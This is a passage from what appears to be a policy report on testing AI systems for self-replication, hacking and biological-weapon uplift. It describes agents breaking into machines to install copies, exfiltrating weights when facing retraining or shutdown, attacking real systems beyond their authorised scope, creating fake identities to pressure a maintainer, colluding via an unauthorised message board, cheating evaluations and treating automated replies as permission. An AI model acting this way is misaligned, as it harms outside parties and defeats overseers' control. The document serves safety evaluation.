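In that experiment, published in May 2026, Air and colleagues of Palisade Research did not give the agent access to the target, a second computer. The agent had to break in, install a model there along with the agent software and instructions, and get the new copy to answer questions. The table shows the results for attacks on the same target.

| Model | Runs in which it refused | Working copy, in the remaining runs |
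|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

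The Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models could not copy theirs, because those weights stay on the companies' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. If an agent installed another model to continue its own work, that would count as replication under a definition based on purpose.

A claim that a developer's AI systems cannot copy themselves can become false within months, as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show. Opus 4.5 took control of the target in every run it did not refuse, and usually copied the weights, but only 6 of the 26 models it started up worked. Three months later, Opus 4.6 got 29 of 34 working. A developer who relied on that last step as a barrier in November could no longer have done so by February.

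The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a computer in the United States and installed itself there, and its copies then did the same in Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without any human help. The test showed that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

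All the targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, suitable hardware and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The researchers also told the agent which computer to attack. The success rates would presumably be much lower against a well-defended company. But Air and colleagues did not tune the open models or their software for the task, and many late failures came from transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of working memory. Someone determined to build a self-replicating agent could fix some of those problems, so the rates are not an upper limit.

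### What a copy needs to survive and spread

Installing one copy is still far from creating a population of agents that nobody can switch off. The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) described that danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which Air and colleagues summarise as a threat from agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. A copy therefore needs money or stolen access to get computing power, and it has to avoid anyone who would remove it.

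Cost is a minor obstacle to self-replication for small models. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. An agent could earn or steal that much, or avoid the expense by taking over someone else's machine. The largest models may need specialised equipment, which is harder to obtain and easier to trace.

The number of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. At Qwen3.5-122B's 19% success rate, a copy would need to attack at least six similar computers. Opus 4.6 would need to attack only two, but the copies it installed ran Qwen, so they would attack with Qwen's abilities. Qwen's success rate also fell to 9% and 6% against the targets used for the second and third links in the chain, and at 6% a copy would need 17 targets.

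Finding enough targets is probably the hardest part. Air and colleagues estimate that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy could make 240 one-hour attempts in that time, so time is not the main constraint. Few computers on the internet have both suitable graphics processors and a flaw that these models can exploit, and the researchers did not test whether an agent could find them. They expect the number of such computers to grow as models shrink and more companies install the hardware.

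Defenders have some advantages too. Moving about 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B's weights creates a lot of traffic, and running a model puts a visible load on a machine. But companies that work with AI routinely move large models, so a simple alarm would produce false positives, and it would miss some copies because the agents used several transfer methods. Nobody tried to remove the copies in this experiment. Persistence, the last of the four steps, still has the least evidence from complete tests.

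To spread itself, a frontier model would first have to get its own weights off the developer's servers, which is called exfiltration. Copying a public model instead would be easier, but that model would be weaker and therefore easier to catch.

### Copying without being asked

None of the success rates so far measure propensity, which is how often a system does something when nobody has asked for it. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate, in findings that covered models released up to October of that year. This is reassuring for ordinary use, but other researchers have sometimes found such behaviour when they gave agents a reason to copy themselves.

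Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, put 21 models in charge of an online service running on a group of linked computers. In one scenario, traffic became too heavy and the model had to restore normal service. Starting extra copies was a sensible response, so the researchers counted only those beyond the number needed. Qwen2.5-72B started too many in all ten trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. In another, the model had to keep the service available while an automatic process repeatedly shut copies down. Claude Sonnet 4 started too many in 90% of these trials, and in 40% it set up a separate deployment that the process was not shutting down.

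Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half the models had a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". That phrase is too strong, because the agents had permission to manage the cluster and a task that extra copies helped them complete, and the cluster's operator could have switched everything off. A guarantee that systems won't copy themselves to computers beyond the developer's control would mostly not cover copies like these. The experiment is better evidence that agents overuse resources they already have.

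A variant of the traffic scenario is more relevant, because the researchers told the agents not to use any cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in 20% of trials instead of 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. Zhang and colleagues write that all the Claude models complied, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still added copies in every trial. When the researchers also threatened o4-mini with shutdown, its rate rose to 30%. They interpret this as a sign of self-preservation, but the difference is only one run out of ten.

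Other experiments have provoked behavior closer to an escape. Air and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. They also cite Alexander Meinke and colleagues (2024), who found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning of plans to replace them. The 2025 Fudan paper reports cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being explicitly told to.

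In the earlier Fudan paper's shutdown experiment, by contrast, Pan and colleagues added code that detected a shutdown signal and ordered the agent to replicate before it stopped. Because the agent was following an order, the result is evidence of its ability to replicate but not of its propensity to do so.

These provoked cases matter because an agent may learn during ordinary work, for example from an email, that its operator plans to replace it. Researchers have not measured how often that happens or how current models respond outside a test. The evidence indicates that unrequested copying is uncommon in ordinary tests, but it cannot establish a rate anywhere near as low as one in 10 million.

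### Which claim a developer can still make

Developers can no longer claim that their most capable models are unable to replicate. Opus 4.6 could break into a weakly defended computer and start a working model there, and developers have released stronger models since. A developer could make a narrower claim, such as that its model cannot sustain a growing population of copies against real defences. Nobody has shown a model doing this, but testing has not been thorough enough to support a guarantee.

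Test results can still support a claim that a weaker model cannot copy itself, though with little margin. In the 2025 Fudan study, 21 of the 32 models never succeeded. Air and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B took control of the target in 9 of 25 runs but never produced a copy, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, produced one in 4 of 31. A developer relying on this claim would have to test every new version, and retest an old version when better agent software for it appeared.

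The claim that a model *will not* replicate can support a guarantee but is not enough for one. GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 56% of runs but went ahead in the other 44%. Refusals also depend heavily on circumstances. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second, and 78% at the third stage. Describing the job as a security exercise was sometimes enough to overcome refusals.

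The remaining claim is that the developer's controls *would stop* a copy. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can limit how much data leaves them, and a large model's weights are hard to move unnoticed. This protects the model's own weights but does not stop an agent from renting a server and downloading a public model. To prevent that, the developer has to control which computers its agents can reach and what they can buy. This is practical for an agent confined to a few approved systems and much harder for one with access to the open internet. The controls can also fail. Air and colleagues cite the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published account of the model's tests. The model found and exploited real software flaws and escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment), but it did not copy any weights.

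Regulators can't assume that companies will collect this evidence on their own. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards, but the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Both companies made these changes while the measured ability was rising, so a law requiring a guarantee about replication would have to require the tests explicitly.

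Developers who publish a model's weights can rely only on the claim that the model cannot copy itself, and for some open models that claim is no longer true. Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself onto easy targets using a single graphics processor, so its developer could not honestly guarantee that it will not do so.

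## Testing whether a system will break into other computers

Developers need to test separately how well a system can break into computers when told to and how often it tries to break into computers nobody told it to attack. An agent sold to professional security testers should be very good at attacking when told to and never attack otherwise, so a high score for hacking skill doesn't show that a system misbehaves. A record free of unauthorized attacks doesn't show that a system is safe either, because it may only have lacked the skill to do harm.

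Testers measure an agent's ability to hack by switching off its safeguards and ordering it to attack. They measure its propensity to hack by giving it a task with limits and checking whether it stays within them. In 2026, several tests of ability also accidentally produced evidence about propensity, because agents with permission to attack a practice target attacked real targets too.

### Simulated company networks

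The simplest tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

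Attacking a company takes dozens of such steps in the right order, across many machines. To test this, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone. One, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover. The agent starts with access to the network, and testers count the steps it completes. They estimate that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

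A second range, Cooling Tower, adds computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck on the ordinary office systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had solved both ranges. The product's name hadn't changed, so a guarantee covering "Mythos Preview" without specifying the version would have become outdated within weeks.

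Neither range had active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the agents. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. To test models against stronger defences, the institute spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

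Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The builders of earlier ranges had planted weaknesses for the agent to find, but Zero Energy had no intentional route in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. The agent's only instruction was to take administrative control of the research network. The table shows how often each model solved each range.

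| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

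A typical attack was also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

The Zero Energy results have several limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own defences, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login details. The results are therefore better evidence of what an agent can do once it has some access to a network than of whether it can break in from outside. The range also had automatic protection software but no people watching for intruders, and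 a competent security team would have time to notice an attack that lasts 15 or 40 hours.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### How far a failed attack can be trusted

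Testers can easily underestimate a model by stopping it too early. Models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and the institute let them use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A model that fails on a small budget might succeed if the tester paid for more tokens.

Tests can also become too easy. To compare models over time, AISI uses a set of shorter tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that the tasks could no longer measure them properly. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest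 tasks, each estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so a developer could not have used the set to find the limit of its ability.

Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets the flag by a shortcut may not have shown the skill the test was meant to measure, though the shortcut is some evidence of its propensity to break rules to complete a task.

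### OpenAI's Critical designation

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had released its first model at the level below, High, only in February.

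OpenAI based the decision on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models must turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, Astra also took control of a computer through flaws it had discovered in a hardened web browser.

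*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports more modest results on real software and hardware. Astra discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but it failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none at the highest level, Elite. The Critical designation therefore doesn't mean that Astra can break into every system.

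Sceptics suspect that companies exaggerate such abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, although Anthropic had presented its model as a huge leap. The institute's range results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first Mythos checkpoint. But their argument is about whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. If both models could take over a simulated network, it is false to claim that either cannot hack.

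A government institute, a private tester and a developer have each found counterexamples to that claim, using different targets. Their tests are too limited to show how far the ability extends, but they do show that it exists. A developer could still say that its model cannot defeat a well-run network with people defending it. These results neither refute nor support that, because the agents faced no such defenders.

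### Attacks on real people during a test

The best-documented case of agents attacking things they had not been told to attack began as an ordinary test of ability. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

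The most serious incident was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to a public open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. In a diagram reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, the agent appears to have wrongly treated the project as connected to its task.

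Several features of the test made such behaviour more likely. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but did not specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a setup mistake made the task appear impossible to finish within the limits. But agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

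The results can't be turned into a failure rate of 10 in 122, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, along with accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token left by the other company's agent. The institute is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If a break-in means access without the owner's permission, their understanding doesn't affect whether they broke in. It does affect the remedy, because clearer instructions would help only an agent that had misunderstood.

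Most of the 19 actions were failed attempts, and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm. A guarantee that counted only successful break-ins would have missed nearly all of them, even though AISI thought several came close to succeeding. That is a good reason to require developers to report failed attempts too.

The agents had been active since 25 July, but the institute's security team noticed only on the 28th, when general monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents' actions in real time, which the institute has since promised to change. It also ran the later Zero Energy tests without internet access. This protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, since human attackers can look things up and download tools.

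### Counting out-of-scope attacks in a simulation

In September, the institute reported how often models carried out such attacks in a test that endangered no one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the test, a security exercise inside a simulation that included an imitation internet. Before its public release, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

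The cyber classifiers were off again. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for unusual routes. The figures count completed attacks, so they do not separate a model's tendency to attack from its ability to do so. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it respected the limits or because it could not carry out such an attack.

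Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions explain only part of the behaviour.

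The main weakness of the test, according to the institute, is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. It is hard to tell in which direction, because a model might attack more freely if the setting seems to involve no real people, or be more careful if someone seems to be watching.

OpenAI's own tests gave almost the opposite result. The company set up "honeypots", tempting targets that an agent should leave alone, in difficult tasks from the evaluation behind an earlier break-in. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also said at the launch that, in another comparison, Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement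 left out the less flattering results from independent testers, although the system card included them.

Both sets of results can be correct, because the honeypot tests tempted a system to attack the infrastructure around an evaluation, while the institute's test tempted it to deceive outside software developers. OpenAI could infer very little about the second behaviour from a score of zero on the first. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to guarantee good behaviour in general, because developers build tests from the incidents they already know about. The institute calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

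### The break-ins of 2026

Other agents did get into real systems that year. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation instructs agents to develop working attacks, but only on its own targets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

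METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. A failure rate per agent would be misleading here, because hundreds of agents failed together. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the incident. That is plausible, but it is easier to show that a safeguard stops a known attack than that it would have stopped the attack at the time.

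At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its security evaluations. It later counted four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April, and that a malicious package published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

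Anthropic then searched its records for other cases. It looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases is reassuring, but the method depends on Claude recognising misconduct by Claude.

A similar accident happened in a test that Irregular ran on OpenAI's models. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but the name the testers invented for the target company turned out to match a real web address. One model broke into the real website and used login details it found to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI about it on 29 July. The model appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise, so this is weaker evidence of a tendency to ignore limits than the Hugging Face attack, though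 the website's owner had not given permission for the break-in.

In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Help Net Security lists the break-in among incidents that happened while companies were testing AI systems, but does not report what instructions the agent had or who detected the break-in.

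In its December article on Zero Energy, Engadget mentions a more recent case, in which an "AI-powered hack" disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. It doesn't explain whether a person directed the attack or which system carried it out. If criminals used a commercial model, the incident would count against the developer's safeguards against misuse. It would be a counterexample to a claim about a system's propensity to hack only if an agent had acted on its own.

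### From the test to the product

These incidents refute any claim that the models themselves will never break into a system without permission. Most of them involved models without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so they don't rule out a guarantee that covers only the complete product. A developer offering that guarantee has to rely heavily on its safeguards and show that they work.

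Some safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the system. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% of requests would have to get past the classifiers. But in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work on many requests, even against the best-defended systems.

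Another set of safeguards is meant to stop the agent from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI monitors the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models in its products and automatically halts activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, the system may then ask the user to review the action before it continues. When software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. Stopping the task is stricter than asking the user, who may have no right to authorise access to someone else's computer.

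The institute's 29.2% is therefore not the failure rate of the released product. The rate with safeguards on should be lower, but a developer would have to measure it by repeating the out-of-scope test on the complete product. The developer would also have to test the ordinary work most customers ask for, such as help with documents, code or shopping, because nearly all the known incidents happened during hacking exercises in which agents had orders to attack something.

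The evidence from ordinary work is encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as giving itself excessive access or getting around controls. That comparison does not show how often either model would fail in use. In another test, when an automated reviewer blocked an action during office work, Astra never tried to get around the decision. These results would support a guarantee for an office assistant better than one for an agent that tests security, because that agent's daily work resembles the conditions in which the break-ins happened.

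### Why developers restrict access instead of removing the ability

A ban on all hacking ability would also stop people from using AI to protect computers. Defenders need much the same skills as attackers, and often have to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during testing, and OpenAI is reporting them to the people who maintain the software. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute has used leading models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform.

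Companies therefore try to control who can use a system's hacking ability. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers get a version that refuses more requests, and accounts the company considers risky face even stricter limits. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes an earlier scheme that relied on identity checks and included banks such as JPMorgan Chase and security firms such as CrowdStrike. Under that scheme, OpenAI could also limit approved customers whose privacy arrangements prevented it from seeing how they used the model.

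These restrictions inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some defensive work, and even some tasks with no obvious connection to security. A small company that cannot get approval may have weaker tools than a large bank, although it probably needs the help more.

Restricting access also works only while no equally capable model is free to download. In 2026, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities will be released between January and April 2027. Defenders with early access would have until then to find and repair the flaws such a model could exploit.

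Even a perfect identity check would not prevent an agent from going beyond its orders, because it only controls who can give them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, the open-source project and the three organisations in Anthropic's case were all working for developers or testers who were authorised to use them.

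## Testing whether a system helps people make biological weapons

Testers can let an agent copy itself or attack a network inside a closed laboratory, but they cannot ask anyone to make a biological weapon, because the attempt would be a crime and could start an outbreak. Such a test would also reveal little about the danger, which depends on how many people want to cause mass death, what they already know, and whether the police stop them.

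Developers therefore rely on substitutes, listed here from least to most realistic. They give models exams on laboratory knowledge, ask experts to probe models for dangerous help, have teams write plans, and watch novices carry out harmless tasks in a real laboratory. The realistic tests are slow and expensive, so there are many exam results but few large laboratory trials.

### Exams in laboratory knowledge

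One widely used exam is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists several statements about it. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Virologists averaged 22.1%. Mythos 5 scored 56%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

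OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar score for Astra, along with its results on three other exams. OpenAI compares each result with a threshold taken from human experts' scores.

| Exam | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
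| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra refused some of the questions, but someone with a working jailbreak might have got the answers. The third column therefore shows an upper limit, in which OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. Astra passes the threshold on the multiple-choice exam only when refusals are counted this way. SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions, and a pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8% on its virology test by that method. Astra scores far above the average virologist on that test however refusals are counted.

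OpenAI suspects that two of the four exams are saturated, meaning that models now score so high that the exams no longer distinguish between them. It is also retiring a protein design exam, partly because some intermediate versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software how many options were correct.

An exam given to an AI system doesn't test whether a beginner could use the system's help. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The exam also doesn't account for the manual skill, equipment and patience that laboratory work requires.

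### Expert probing and written plans

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and rate the help they get at each stage. Anthropic gave its testers an early version of Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards. The testers described it as a force multiplier for expert research, and two biologists rated it as good as a knowledgeable specialist or better. They also found that it invented citations, made arithmetic errors and presented optimistic plans that it withdrew when challenged. Sometimes it identified a flaw in a request but carried it out anyway.

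It is hard to tell from these ratings how much the model would help a beginner. An expert can get more out of the model than a beginner could, which makes the help look greater, but an expert also has less to gain from it. Red-teaming also usually has no comparison group, so the experts have to estimate what they would have managed without the model.

Planning trials, in which teams write a plan and independent experts grade it, are closer to an experiment. In Anthropic's biological trial, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled user of language models, reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had a critical gap when examined closely. A separate trial on chemical agents compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the chemists with the model did significantly better,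 but with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result.

Anthropic's most worrying result came from a defensive exercise about protecting crops from an engineered plant disease. Six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat every specialist pair. The pairs had 16 hours, and graders estimated that their plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But every pair had access to the model, so the time saved is an estimate rather than a measurement, and the ranking is based on only six pairs.

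A plan that experts rate highly may still fail in the lab. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test experimentally whether its model's designs would work.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

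All participants were given five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, but met it when the researchers counted only people who had attended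 nearly every session.

"No significant difference" means that chance could plausibly explain the gap between the groups. The models may still have helped, since a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

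The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the lower end, AI would have reduced success by misleading people, and at the upper end it would have made success more than two and a half times as likely. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least somewhat. They designed this analysis after the low completion rates had become a problem, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed in advance, but it uses far more of the evidence.

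Partial progress is evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the other group. This matters because a real attacker could keep working after eight weeks, and one who had got further by then might finish in 16.

The trial also shows that exam scores can be a poor guide to how much a model helps in the laboratory. The team had chosen the models for their high scores on biology exams, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second and the eighth week, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

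AI could help more or less in a real attempt than it did in the trial. Participants were given a laboratory, equipment and materials, and did not have to combine the tasks into a single project, so the tasks were easier than making a virus while working alone. But participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. The models are also now old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

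### How large a trial would rule uplift out

In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that the system makes no difference unless the data show otherwise. A developer who wants to guarantee that uplift is small has to start by assuming that the system gives too much help, and test whether the data rule that out. Drug researchers use the same design, called an equivalence or non-inferiority trial, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

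The developer first has to choose a margin, the largest uplift it is willing to accept. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone and the margin is five percentage points. The developer also accepts a 5% risk of clearing a system whose true uplift is exactly at the margin, and wants an 80% chance of clearing a system that gives no uplift at all. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is then:

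(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 235

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the results of the two groups vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the margin. The total is 470 people, about three times as many as in the 2025 trial. Even with that many people, a harmless system would fail one time in five.

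The calculation assumes that the system truly gives no uplift, that participants succeed or fail independently, and that no results are missing. It also uses an approximation that becomes unreliable when few participants succeed. Changing the assumptions or the margin can raise the number steeply.

| Success with internet only | True uplift | Margin | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
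| 5% | None | 5 points | 235 |
| 5% | 2 points | 5 points | 774 |
| 30% | None | 5 points | 1,039 |
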